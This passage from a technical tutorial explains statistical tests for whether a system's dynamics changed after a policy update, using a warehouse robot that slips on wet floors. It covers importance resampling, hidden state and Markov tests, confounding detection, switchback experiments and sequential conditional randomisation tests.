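1. Choose a test policy π_test that uses only the variables in S.
2. Give each step the weight π_test(a | x_S) / π_old(a | x), where π_old is the policy that collected the data and x_S stands for the variables in S.
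3. In each regime, draw m different steps, so that the probability of drawing a particular group of steps is proportional to the product of their weights.
4. Run an ordinary invariance test on the resampled steps, conditioning on S.

In the example, the test policy could be a coin toss. Steps on which the old policy took its usual action then get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and steps with the rarer action get 0.5/0.1 = 5. In the resampled data, the action is independent of X1, and the average outcome is about zero in both regimes. Unlike the earlier weights, which matched the states and actions of two regimes, these correct only for how the policy picked the action, so the regimes can still differ in X1 and X2.

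Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, developed the resampling method for hypothesis tests in general. It works with any test that has the right level on data from the target distribution, including tests whose statistic is not an average over steps. But it has several requirements:

- **The resample must be small.** Its size m has to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of steps n. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the method may discard most of the data. Thams and colleagues show that no resampling scheme can avoid this requirement.
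- **The weights must not vary too much.** Formally, the average squared weight has to be finite. If the old policy takes an action only 1% of the time, the weight for that action is 50 in the example. If the old policy never takes it, no weight can make up for the missing steps.
- **The tester must know the old policy** or be able to estimate it well enough. Engineers usually know it for a software system, but a hospital would have to estimate how its doctors choose doses.

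The theory also assumes that steps are independent. Along a trajectory, earlier actions may have influenced the current value of U, so the tester would generally have to multiply the weights over many steps, and these products have very high variance. Saengkyongam and colleagues leave systems with state dynamics to future work.

The choice of test policy affects the test's power. In the example, choosing actions by coin toss makes {X1, X2} look invariant although it is not. Given X1 = +1, U averages 0.6 in the first regime, but the outcome is U after one action and −U after the other, so the outcomes average to zero. The same happens in the second regime. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if a set is invariant under one policy that uses only the set's variables, it is invariant under all such policies, assuming that no exact cancellation of this kind occurs. They also describe a safer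 procedure, which runs a separate test for each action, as if the policy always took it, and applies a Bonferroni correction. In the example, this would detect the difference between 0.6 and −0.6. Another of their methods uses half of the data to search for the test policy with the smallest p-value and the other half to run the test.

They tested the method on simulated data with three actions and an old policy that used both X1 and X2. For step 4, they used a rank-based version of the invariant residual distribution test. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each of five sample sizes, from 1,000 to 81,000 total steps.

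| Set | Truly invariant? | How often the test accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| {X2} | Yes | High at all sample sizes |
| Empty set | No | Falling as the sample grew |
| {X1} | No | Falling as the sample grew |
| {X1, X2} | No | Falling as the sample grew |

With the smaller number of regimes, the test rejected {X2} in fewer than the 5% of runs its level allows. Saengkyongam and colleagues attribute this to errors in the fitted model, because the level was correct when they used the true average outcome instead. Dividing the same total number of steps among more regimes made the test more powerful.

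These simulations test which sets are invariant, assuming that the mechanism behind R is fixed. Someone testing whether the mechanism is fixed has to know in advance that {X2} blocks every path. Otherwise, a rejection could mean either that the mechanism changed or that the set left a path open.

### Warfarin doses on four continents

Saengkyongam and colleagues also used records of about 5,700 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin. The right dose varies widely between patients and depends partly on their genes. The records came from 21 research groups on four continents, but the data didn't include each group's continent, so the researchers sorted the groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients. The possible actions were a low, medium or high dose, and the reward depended on how far that dose was from the patient's known best dose. The researchers simulated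 the dosing decisions with a policy based on body mass index, so they knew π_old exactly, which would be unusual in a real clinic.

The researchers kept the ten features that best predicted the dose, which still gives 1,024 possible sets. No feature appeared in every set accepted at the 5% level, perhaps because the features are closely correlated. But every accepted set contained either the patient's race or the gene VKORC1, which suggests that at least one of them influences the outcome, directly or indirectly. When they trained dosing policies on three clusters and tested them on the fourth, policies based on invariant sets did about as well as policies that ignored the regimes.

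In a second experiment, they recreated the problem with X1. They removed the two genetic features, added an artificial feature that depended on those two differently in each cluster, and let the old policy use it. In three of the four clusters, policies based on invariant sets now earned more than the alternatives, and nearly as much as policies whose designers knew which feature to avoid. They didn't in the fourth, where the test had failed to exclude the artificial feature, possibly because the other three clusters didn't differ enough.

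### Irrelevant variables and overlap

Given these dangers, it may seem safest to condition on everything recorded before the step. But irrelevant variables can greatly reduce the test's power.

Suppose each regime has 300 fast wet steps, and slipping doesn't depend on the aisle. The old policy took 270 of these steps in the north aisles and 30 in the south, while the new policy did the reverse. If the tester ignores the aisles, the test can detect a rise in the slip probability from 0.20 to 0.30 with 80% power. If the tester compares north steps only with north steps and south with south, each comparison has 270 steps from one regime but only 30 from the other. The two comparisons together are about as informative as 108 steps per regime, so the slip probability would have to rise to about 0.37 for the same power.

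The odometer reading is an extreme case because it is always higher after an update than before, so a tester who conditions on it has no comparable steps left. It also raises a question about the rule, because wheels wear with distance and worn wheels slip more. If the recorded state includes wear, the law given that state may never change, and the test has nothing to detect. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which causes to adjust for and which ones the test should reveal. If the question is whether the floor and wheels behave as before, wetness belongs in the conditioning set, but wear should be left out if the test is meant to detect it.

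### Choosing variables for a transition model

A robot with a camera records thousands of variables, most of which have nothing to do with how it moves. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues study how to find the ones that do in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020). A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a block MDP, the system sees observations instead of the state, but each observation can come from only one state. Zhang and colleagues consider environments that have the same states and dynamics but produce different observations, for example because someone moved a sensor or changed the lighting.

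If variables at one time can affect only the reward at that time and the variables at the next, then the current variables and action are the only possible direct causes of the next state, so there is no need to search further back. Under this assumption, a system can provably ignore everything except the variables that affect the reward and their direct and indirect causes. These variables are enough to model the reward and their own dynamics in every environment of the family.

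In the CartPole benchmark, for example, a program balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. To predict later rewards, the program also needs the two velocities, because they determine the next position and angle. A tester can find the variables to condition on in the same way, by starting with the coordinates that matter and adding their direct causes, then the causes of those, until nothing new appears.

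The tester should leave irrelevant variables out of the next state as well as the conditioning set, because their dynamics may differ between environments, as they do in one version of Zhang and colleagues' model. If a screen in the background of a robot's camera image starts to play a different video, a test of the whole next image will reject the hypothesis of fixed dynamics even though the robot moves as before.

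Each coordinate of the next state can have its own conditioning set. In the usual CartPole simulation, which ignores friction, the direct causes are:

| Coordinate of the next state | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| Cart position | Position, cart velocity |
| Cart velocity | Cart velocity, angle, angular velocity, push |
| Pole angle | Angle, angular velocity |
| Angular velocity | Angle, angular velocity, push |

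Conditioning on fewer variables increases the overlap between regimes. If the old policy keeps the cart on the left half of the track and the new one keeps it on the right, no two steps from different regimes share the same full state, so a test that conditions on all four coordinates has no matching steps to compare. But position affects only the next position, so the tester can leave it out of the tests for the other three coordinates, which can then use steps from the whole track. The tests for position and angle don't need to condition on the push, so they work even if the two policies never push in the same direction. Testing each coordinate separately can also help locate a change.

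Zhang and colleagues assume that the coordinates of the next observation are independent of one another given the current one, so the separate tests together cover the whole transition law. This assumption fails if, for example, a gust of wind can push the cart and the pole at the same moment. Each later test must then also condition on the next-state coordinates already tested. These coordinates belong to the same moment as the outcome, so if the joint law is fixed, the conditional distributions being compared are fixed too.

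Leaving out a variable is safe only if it isn't a cause. If the track slopes at its right end, position affects the cart's velocity, and a set that omits position will produce a false rejection when the new policy moves the cart there. Physical knowledge is often the best guide to which variables are causes. Without it, engineers can run invariant causal prediction on records of several earlier policies from a period when they trust that the dynamics were stable, and fix the sets before they look at the new data. They shouldn't choose a set because it passes on the data under test. When a worse floor coincided with a more cautious policy, only the empty set passed, even though the dynamics had changed.

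## What goes wrong when part of the state is hidden?

A tester can only condition on variables that are in the log. A robot may have no sensor for a wet floor, or its camera may capture a puddle while the log stores only position and speed. In both cases wetness is hidden state, because it affects the next state and the tester can't hold it fixed. Even a test that works as designed can then report a change in the dynamics when there was none, or miss a real one.

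### Two errors on an unrecorded floor

In this version of the example, the robot's log doesn't record wetness. As before, the new policy raises the share of the robot's fast steps taken on wet floor from 10% to 50%, which alone raises their slip rate from 0.065 to 0.125. Given only the recorded variables, the next state does depend on the regime, so a good test will reject the invariance hypothesis, and more data will make the rejection more certain. The engineers make a mistake only if they then attribute the rejection to an exogenous shift and send someone to inspect the floor.

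For the opposite error, let the wet share fall from 50% to 10% while the slip probability on wet floor rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The slip probability given "fast" is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125

before the change and

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125

after it. Wet floor has become four times as slippery, but a test at the 5% level will reject only 5% of the time, however long the robot runs. If a later policy returns to the old routes, the slip rate will jump to 0.425.

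The two effects needn't cancel exactly. With 1,000 fast steps in each regime and counts equal to their expected values, the test of two proportions would miss any new slip probability on wet floor between 0.55 and 1. If the floor had not changed, the test would reject, because the overall slip rate would have fallen to 0.065.

### How the policy gets into the observed law

Split the full state into a recorded part o and a hidden part h. By the averaging formula given earlier for an omitted cause, the law that a tester can estimate is the true law, P(o′ | o, h, a), averaged over h with weights P_E(h | o, a). The true law may be the same in every regime. The weights usually aren't, and Bayes' rule shows why:

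P_E(h | o, a) ∝ P_E(h | o) · π_E(a | o, h)

The first factor is how common each hidden condition is among steps with the same recorded state. This depends on past actions, because they brought the robot to its current location. The second factor is how the robot's choice of action varies with the hidden condition. This choice can vary even if the robot has no wetness sensor. For example, a robot that slows down for a while after each slip will be slow more often on wet floor.

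If the engineers pick the present action at random, the second factor no longer depends on h and drops out. The first factor stays. Whether this is enough depends on how the new policy came to have more fast steps on wet floor. Suppose the engineers set the speed by coin toss in a small random share of steps and compare only the fast steps among those:

| What the new policy changed | Slip rate, ordinary fast steps, old and new | Slip rate, coin-toss fast steps, old and new |
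|---|---|---|
| It no longer slows down on wet floor (half the floor is wet) | 0.065 and 0.125 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| It takes a wetter route, always at high speed | 0.065 and 0.125 | 0.065 and 0.125 |

In the first row, the coin toss removes the whole difference. In the second, some difference remains because the robot has already reached the loading bay before the toss. Resampling old records to imitate a coin toss has the same limit unless the weights also account for the earlier actions. To remove the effect of the past, the engineers would have to give both policies the same past, for example by choosing at random every few minutes which policy controls the robot.

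### Models that fail when the policy changes

The same averaging affects learned models used for planning. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which predict quantities such as future rewards without using or generating the full observations in between. This saves a lot of computation when the observations are images. The game-playing program MuZero uses a model of this kind.

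Their main example is a small decision problem. An agent visits a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and then either hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging a teddy bear earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5 and running earns 0. The partial model predicts the reward from the two actions, "visit forest" and "hug", without the type of bear. The correct average for someone who hugs regardless is 0.25, but the model learns the average over the bears that the agent chose to hug:

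| Policy that collected the data | Teddy bears among hugged bears | Learned average reward for hugging |
|---|---|---|
| Hugs 90% of teddy bears and 10% of grizzlies | 90% | 0.85 |
| Hugs at random | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hugs 10% of teddy bears and 90% of grizzlies | 10% | −0.35 |

The bears and rewards are the same in every row. If the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, staying is the best choice, because even an agent that hugs only teddy bears averages 0.5 in the forest. An agent that plans with the model from the first row will go to the forest. Rezende and colleagues point out that a medical model could similarly learn that leaving the hospital makes people healthier.

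The same problem arises when a variable is logged but left out of the model. For example, a tester might compare where the robot is ten steps later, given its starting state and its ten actions, without using the logged states in between. The actions respond to those states, so the ten-step distribution depends on the policy even when the one-step distribution doesn't.

Rezende and colleagues repair the model by adding a variable that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, so that the action depends on the internal state only through this variable. Causal theorists call such a variable a backdoor. One choice is the action the agent intended before a random exploration step could replace it. Suppose the agent intends to hug every teddy bear and run from every grizzly. When it intends to hug and does, it earns 1. When it intends to run but hugs by chance, it earns −0.5. Each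 intention occurs half the time, so the average reward for hugging is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

which is correct. The repair needs random exploration, since without it the agent would never hug a bear that it meant to run from.

A tester could use the same correction on the robot that used to slow down on wet floor. Suppose the log contains the intended speed, and the robot occasionally goes at a random speed instead. Under the old policy, fast steps slip at a rate of 0.065 when the robot intended to go fast and 0.185 when it intended to go slowly, because it mostly intended to go slowly on wet floor. The two intentions are equally common, so the corrected rate is the average, 0.125, which matches the rate under the new policy. Conditioning on the intended speed alone would not work, because the floor is mostly dry when the robot intends to go fast under the old policy, but not under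 the new one. The correction doesn't remove the effect of past actions, so it wouldn't help with the wetter route.

Rezende and colleagues first computed what each kind of model would learn from 500 random policies in the forest. The uncorrected model overestimated the reward the agent could achieve, and the overestimate was larger when the data came from a better policy. The corrected model always predicted at least as much reward as that policy earned, and the agent could always achieve the predicted reward. In the version with the option to stay at home, a search with the uncorrected model kept choosing the forest.

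The problem also appeared in larger environments. In a simplified Pac-Man game, with all models trained on data from the same policy, planning with the uncorrected model earned visibly less than planning with the corrected one. In a three-dimensional maze, food appeared at random on the left or right, so an imagined walk to one side should have ended at food half the time. The corrected model produced food in about 50% of its imagined walks, while the uncorrected one produced it too often. Rezende and colleagues say that their correction handles changes of policy but not other changes in the environment, which are the ones a tester wants to find.

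### When observed and causal probabilities differ

Conditional probabilities from a log describe what followed an action when the system chose it. Engineers often want the causal probability, which describes what would follow if someone imposed the action. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that the two agree whenever the conditioning set contains all the direct causes of the action. They expect this to hold when a system learns from its own experience, because the system has access to whatever it based its actions on. The two can differ when the system learns from records of someone else's decisions that omit something the decision-maker observed.

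In their example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. The player knows their own health, so the scoring probability of 1/2 that they learn from experience is also the causal value. A coach who records only positions also sees half of close-range shots go in. But if the coach orders a shot, the player may be injured, so the probability of scoring is only 1/4. A driving system that learns from drone footage could make the same mistake if the human drivers braked in response to tail lights that the drone didn't record.

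An engineer with an incomplete log may lack information that the robot used to choose its actions. It therefore helps to log everything the policy takes as input, including camera features and any memory it carries from step to step.

However, a probability can be causal and still change with the policy. The player's 1/2 is an average over healthy and unhealthy goalkeepers. If the team starts choosing weaker opponents, so that 80% of goalkeepers are unhealthy, the player will score with 80% of close shots, even though shooting works as before. Knowing all the causes of the present action removes only the second factor in the weights.

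### Testing for hidden state

Earlier steps often carry information about hidden state. Suppose the robot always goes fast, 10% of its floor is wet, and wetness usually stays the same from one step to the next. After a slip, the floor is wet with probability 0.31, so the next step slips with probability 0.096. After a step without a slip, the next step slips with probability 0.063. If the log recorded wetness, knowing whether the previous step slipped would not help predict the next slip.

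This is the idea behind a test of the Markov property, which holds if the next state is independent of everything earlier once the current state and action are known. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed the test for systems that make sequences of decisions. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random functions f of the state and g of the state and action. Shi and colleagues use sines and cosines of random weighted sums, which can detect differences in the whole distribution and not only in averages.
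2. Train a forward model that predicts f at the next step from the current state and action, and a backward model that predicts g at the previous step from the current state and action. They use random forests.
3. For several gaps q, starting from zero, multiply the forward error by an earlier backward error and average the product over all times and trajectories:

   [f(s_{t+q+1}) − forecast from (s_{t+q}, a_{t+q})] · [g(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) − forecast from (s_t, a_t)]

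4. Scale each average by the square root of the number of products, and take the largest absolute value over all functions and gaps.
5. Simulate normal variables with the same estimated variances and correlations, and reject if the real maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated maxima.

If the Markov property holds, the forward error has mean zero given the past, so the products average to zero. As in the generalised covariance measure, a small error in one model does little harm if the other is accurate. Shi and colleagues train the models on different trajectories from the ones they use to compute the products. Their theory for the backward model requires a fixed policy that uses only the current state, so an engineer shouldn't run the test across a change of policy.

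If the test rejects, the engineer can add the previous state and action to the current state and test again, going back one more step each time until the test passes. If it still rejects with a long history, Shi and colleagues conclude that the system has hidden state that a short history can't replace.

They applied this to eight weeks of data from six patients with type 1 diabetes, grouping glucose, meals, exercise and insulin doses by hour. With one, two, three and four hours of data in the state, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at the 1% level they chose four hours. The policy trained with four hours also had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour and −57.5 for two. With only six patients, the difference between two and four hours may well be noise.

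A p-value of 0.068 is weak support for a complete state. Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that the test sometimes rejected too often in later simulations. Shi considers a newer version, which replaces the random forests with generative neural networks, more reliable. On the diabetes data, the newer version also selects four hours at the 5% level, with a higher p-value of 0.24.

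In the Tiger problem, a standard benchmark, a tiger sits behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for it but hears the correct side 70% of the time. No finite history makes this problem Markov, because every earlier sound adds evidence about where the tiger is. Shi and colleagues simulated 50, 100 or 200 trajectories of 20 steps. At the 10% level, their test rejected the Markov hypothesis in well over half the runs in almost every setting, and its power fell as they added more history. When they included the tiger's true position in the state, the rejection rate was close to the significance level.

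### Each test assumes what the other one checks

Using a Markov test as a first step before a test of the transition law creates a circularity. The Markov test's null hypothesis is that a single, unchanging law generates every step, so Shi's survey lists stationarity as an assumption and refers to separate tests for it. Those tests generally need a complete state. For example, the argument that deviations from a known law average to zero requires that the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action.

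Suppose the logged state includes wetness and every other physical cause of slipping, but halfway through the record the slip probability on wet floor rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Over the whole record, a wet step slips with probability 0.33 if the previous wet step slipped and 0.29 if it didn't, because a slip makes it more likely that the step comes from the later half. With enough data, the Markov test will still reject, because the date of the step acts as a hidden variable. An unrecorded wet patch also makes slips predict further slips, so we can't tell from the rejection alone whether the slip probability changed or part of the state was missing.

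The engineers can partly escape by running the Markov test within one regime, over a stretch in which the policy was fixed and they have independent reasons to trust the floor, such as a recent inspection. A rejection there points to missing state, though drift within the stretch remains possible. A pass is harder to interpret, because two kinds of hidden state leave no trace for the test to find:

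- **Hidden state that is new at every step.** If each step is wet or dry independently of the last, earlier slips don't help to predict the next one. The test will pass in both regimes, even though the slip rate is 0.065 in one and 0.125 in the other.
- **Hidden state that never changes within the data.** In a single Tiger trajectory, the tiger stays behind one door, so while the agent listens, the sounds are independent draws with fixed probabilities. The test can detect the tiger only because it pools trajectories with the tiger in different places. A warehouse that is damp throughout one regime and dry throughout the next will likewise pass in each.

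Both of these can still make a comparison between regimes reject.

### Adding history to the state

If the record contains information about the hidden state, adding history can make the comparison between regimes valid again. Schulte and Poupart's rule for updating the probabilities of the hidden states after each step shows why. It uses the new observation, the action and the environment's laws, but not the policy, because an action that the policy chose from the record alone gives no further information about the hidden state once the record is known.

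If both regimes start with the same distribution of hidden states, the weights in the averaging formula don't depend on the policy once we condition on the whole record. Any remaining difference in the next observation must then come from the environment.

In practice, the tester can only use a limited history. The table shows how much a limited history helps with the wetter route if the robot always goes fast and has stayed on the same patch of floor. When the robot arrived, that patch was wet with probability 10% under the old policy and 50% under the new one.

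| History on the same patch | Probability of a slip next, old policy | Probability of a slip next, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 step, a slip | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| 20 steps, 4 slips | 14.7% | 19.1% |
| 50 steps, 10 slips | 19.9% | 20.0% |

Adding one earlier step to the state barely changes the gap between the policies. With 50 steps, it is almost certain from the history whether the patch is wet, and the gap closes. But a fast robot is unlikely to spend 50 steps on one patch, and a state with 50 steps of history has so many coordinates that the same state will hardly ever occur in both regimes. A short summary, such as the slip rate over the last minute, loses some information but is much easier to match across regimes. A better sensor reading may help more than either. If the log contains the robot's position and puddles stay where they are, conditioning on position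 removes most of the gap.

### What invariant causal prediction still guarantees

When the set of candidate variables is complete, invariant causal prediction selects, with high probability, only direct causes of the outcome. Pfister and colleagues explain that a weaker guarantee holds when some variables are hidden, even if a hidden variable affects both the outcome and the predictors. Under suitable assumptions, the variables common to all invariant sets are ancestors of the outcome, meaning direct or indirect causes. One of these assumptions is faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise only because effects happen to cancel. Allowing for hidden variables reduces the method's power to find causes.

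This is useful for an engineer who wants to know which inputs matter, but it doesn't help explain a rejection. When a new policy changes the distribution of a hidden cause, there may be no invariant set among the recorded variables. The test will then reject every set and the output will be empty, just as when the mechanism itself changes. An exogenous shift and a policy-induced shift in hidden wetness can therefore produce the same empty output, which satisfies the guarantee in both cases.

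### Detecting hidden confounding from several environments

A confounder is a variable that affects both the action and the outcome, such as floor wetness for a robot that slows down on wet floors. In general, nobody can check for hidden confounders in a single dataset. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) shows that this is possible with data from many environments, such as hospitals, if each part of the system varies between environments independently of the other parts.

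Their test compares two observations from the same environment. Suppose a company has many warehouses, and the floor is 10% wet in half of them and 90% wet in the rest. Its robots go fast on 90% of dry steps and 10% of wet ones, and the log omits wetness. Two steps are picked at random from one warehouse, and the first was fast. If the second was also fast, the warehouse is probably a dry one, and the probability that the first step slipped is 5.5%. If the second was slow, that probability is 8.8%. The second step's speed helps predict whether the first slipped because both depend on how wet the warehouse is.

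Without confounding, this dependence disappears. If the robots chose their speed by coin toss, the second step's speed would carry no information about the floor. The full procedure is:

1. Pick two different observations, i and j, from every environment.
2. Across environments, test whether the action in j is independent of the outcome in i, given the action in i and the recorded covariates of both.
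3. Repeat with fresh pairs until the data run out, and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent tests.

Karlsson and Krijthe compared their test for confounding with a simpler one that checks whether the outcome is independent of the environment given the action. The simpler test has the same form as a test of the invariance hypothesis. They simulated 500 environments without confounding and let the outcome's mechanism vary slightly between them. The simpler test reported confounding more often as this variation grew, while the false detection rate of their test stayed at about 5%. So under their assumptions, their test can distinguish confounding from a change in the mechanism, which the invariance test can't.

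But the assumption of independent variation is a problem for an engineer who has just deployed a new policy. A software update may change both the robot's routes and the way it chooses its speed, so the amount of wet floor and the speed rule will vary together. Karlsson and Krijthe find that such dependence can cause false detections. They therefore suggest reading a rejection as evidence of either confounding or dependent mechanisms, and a non-rejection as evidence of no confounding. The second reading requires that the test has enough power and that the treatment rule or the distribution of the hidden variable varies between environments.

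A clean result wouldn't rule out all harmful hidden state either. In the coin-toss version of the warehouses, wetness is not a confounder, so this test should find nothing. But the slip rate for fast steps is still 0.065 in the dry warehouses and 0.185 in the wet ones, so a test of the invariance hypothesis would reject it. The difference again comes from the part of the averaging formula that randomizing the action doesn't remove.

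The test also needs many environments, because each round uses only one pair from each. Comparing one period before an update with one after it gives a sample size of two, whereas a fleet spread over hundreds of sites might provide enough environments. In simulations, detection improved with the number of environments, the strength of the confounding and the number of observations per environment. Karlsson and Krijthe also built a partly artificial dataset from records of twin births, with each US state as an environment and up to five confounders. The more confounders they adjusted for, the less often the test detected the remaining confounding, partly because there was less of it and probably also because conditional independence tests lose power as the conditioning set grows.

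## How can a rejection be traced to its cause?

When a test on records from before and after an update rejects the invariance hypothesis, there are five main explanations:

- The mechanism changed, for example because the floor got worse.
- The distribution of some hidden state moved.
- The log of states or actions is faulty. The update may have switched it from executed to commanded speeds.
- People or other machines react to the new policy in ways that the log doesn't capture.
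- It was a false alarm.

An engineer can make two checks without running an experiment. The first is to repeat the test on new data, since a valid test at the 5% level will falsely reject twice in a row only 0.25% of the time. If the test's level is wrong, though, repeating it will repeat the error, so the engineer should also run it on resampled data from a single regime. The second check is to feed the same raw sensor readings to both versions of the logging software and compare the output.

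To separate the remaining explanations, engineers have to control which policy runs when.

### Keep the old policy on part of the traffic

Suppose a warehouse updates most of its robots but leaves the old software on a few. The engineers then compare records from the old-policy robots before and after the update. If the outcomes of the same action in the same recorded state have changed for these robots too, a change in their policy can't be the reason.

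This holds under two assumptions. First, hidden conditions must have settled before the comparison starts. If robots carry water out of the loading bay, the aisles may keep getting wetter for weeks after a policy is introduced, even though the policy stays the same. Comparing early and late records from before the update can show whether conditions were still changing. Second, the two groups of robots must not affect each other. Updated robots could spread water in aisles that the old ones use, or workers could learn to avoid all robots because of how the updated ones drive. Keeping the groups in separate buildings helps prevent both effects.

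A change in transitions under the old policy doesn't prove that the transition law has changed. Rain may have made the floor wetter for every robot, and if the log doesn't record wetness, the higher slip rate will look like a change in the law. If transitions under the old policy haven't changed, the cause probably came with the new policy, but this evidence covers only the states and actions that still occur under the old one.

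The old-policy group can be fairly small if there are plenty of earlier records. Detecting a rise in the slip probability from 0.20 to 0.30 with 80% power then requires about 140 fast wet steps in that group, compared with 294 per regime when both samples are the same size.

### Run both policies over the same period

The engineers can also choose at random, before each episode, which policy will control a robot. Both policies then face the same weather and floor wear on average. If their next states still differ given the recorded state and action, the difference points to hidden state or reactions, or to a logging fault in one version, rather than to changes over time.

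The timing of the difference within an episode also helps identify its cause. At the first step, the policies have not yet taken any actions that could make hidden conditions differ. If both policies use only recorded variables, a difference at that step suggests that people reacted immediately or that the record is faulty. A difference that appears only later suggests that earlier actions led to different hidden conditions, or that people needed time to react.

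Assigning policies to long stretches of data leaves fewer independent assignments, which makes comparisons less precise. In an example from *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026), a platform randomly picks one of two fares for each block of requests, so 20,000 requests provide only 20 independent assignments. Suppose a robot has 20 blocks of 1,000 comparable steps, and its slip rate averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between blocks. The difference in average slip rate between ten old-policy blocks and ten new-policy blocks then has a standard error of about 0.023, compared with about 0.006 if all the steps were independent.

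The tester can add up the residual products of the generalised covariance measure within each episode and compute the standard error from the episode totals. Conditions left over from one episode can affect the next, so leaving a gap between episodes may help. Shuffling the block labels is not a valid test. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes an exact test that simulates new assignments, but its null hypothesis is that the outcomes would have been the same under any assignment. Two policies that take different actions violate this even if the transition law is fixed.

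### Toss a coin at every step

The third design is the coin toss before each action that came up earlier as a way around Shah and Peters's theorem. It also removes the influence of hidden state. In general, the robot draws a label k with probability p_k, independently of everything that has happened so far, and policy k picks the action. The probability that the draw gives k and that policy k then picks action a is p_k · π_k(a | s). Dividing by the total over all policies gives the probability of the label once the state and action are known:

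P(k | s, a) = p_k · π_k(a | s) / Σ_j p_j · π_j(a | s)

Suppose each policy is used half the time. On wet floor, the old policy goes fast with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.9, so a fast wet step has the new label with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. On dry floor, both go fast with probability 0.9, so a fast dry step has the new label with probability 0.5.

If the environment responds only to the action, the next state says nothing more about the label. Given all the recorded states and actions, the labels are then independent draws from these probabilities. Redrawing the labels, as described earlier, therefore gives an exact test. Emmanuel Candès and co-authors introduced it in 2018 as the conditional randomisation test:

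1. Compute a statistic T that measures how strongly the next state depends on the label, given the state and action.
2. Redraw all the labels from the formula and recompute T. Repeat this M times.
3. Compute the p-value as (1 + number of redrawn values at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

The test has the right level at any sample size and with any statistic, and it needs no model of the transition law. The tester only has to know the rules of the randomisation, as *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (2023) points out for experiments that adapt to a subject's earlier behaviour. But if each policy keeps learning from its own steps, changing an early label would have changed later policies, so the tester can't redraw the labels independently.

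### Why hidden state alone does not cause a rejection

The coin toss comes after the hidden condition is in place, so the condition is equally common under both labels. If both policies use only recorded variables, their choices don't vary with the condition either, so the weights in the averaging formula for hidden state are the same for both labels. Fast steps therefore include the same mix of unrecorded wet and dry floor under either label. The new policy may have taken the robot to a wetter part of the warehouse, but the next coin toss doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

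This argument fails if a policy uses something missing from the log, such as a camera's view of a puddle. If a policy slows down for puddles, its fast steps are more likely to be on dry floor, so the label carries information about wetness. Engineers can fix this without storing the images by having the robot log, at each step, the probability each policy would have given the chosen action. These numbers are enough to compute the correct probability of each label.

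When this test rejects, the environment may be responding to something about the software other than the recorded action. For example, the new version may have turned off a warning sound, so people step in front of the robot. Or the log may leave out part of the action, such as how sharply the robot steers. The engineers can also check the records without looking at any next state. In the example, 90% of fast wet steps should have the new label. If only 70% do, there is a mistake in the logged states, actions or labels, or in the engineers' copy of a policy.

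This test can't detect a floor that wears down over months or workers who slowly get used to the robots. If both policies are deterministic, only steps where they choose the same action are informative, because on every other step the action reveals the label.

The tester can apply the formula to whole episodes by multiplying the action probabilities over all steps. Hidden state still doesn't cause a rejection, because the environment's part of the calculation cancels. But after three fast wet steps, the odds in favour of the new policy would be 9³ = 729 to 1, so the redrawn labels would nearly always equal the real ones and the test would have almost no power.

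### Testing while the data come in

Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, give a version that engineers can check after every step. "Model-X" means that the tester knows the distribution of one variable, here the label, given the variables in the conditioning set. Before each step, the tester chooses a non-negative function h, usually an estimate of how likely each next state is under each label. The step then contributes the factor

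h(k, s, a, s′) / Σ_j P(j | s, a) · h(j, s, a, s′)

If the next state doesn't depend on the label, this factor has an expected value of 1 for any h. As with the running likelihood ratio, the tester multiplies the factors and rejects when the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

Suppose the new software steers more sharply than the old, but the log omits steering. Fast wet steps slip with probability 0.30 under the new software and 0.10 under the old. Suppose also that both labels have probability 0.5 and that h equals the true probabilities.

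| Outcome | Factor, new label | Factor, old label | Average if the label doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 | 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 | 1 |
| No slip | 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 | 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 | 1 |

The average is 1 after a step with or without a slip, so the engineers don't need to know how slippery the floor is. This avoids the false alarms that came from an estimated reference law. With these slip rates, the product typically reaches 20 after about 90 fast wet steps. If the new label had probability 0.9 instead, it would take about 280 steps, because few would have the old label.

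Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022), in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting*, use a prediction model instead of probabilities for the next state. Their test works as follows:

1. Train a model on earlier steps to predict the next state from the state, action and label.
2. For the new step, draw a dummy label from P(k | s, a).
3. Compare the model's error with the real label and with the dummy. Set W to 1 if the real label gives the smaller error, −1 if it gives the larger one and 0 if they are equal.
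4. Multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 + v·W, where v is a stake between 0 and 1. Do this for many values of v and average the totals.
5. Reject when the average reaches 1/α.

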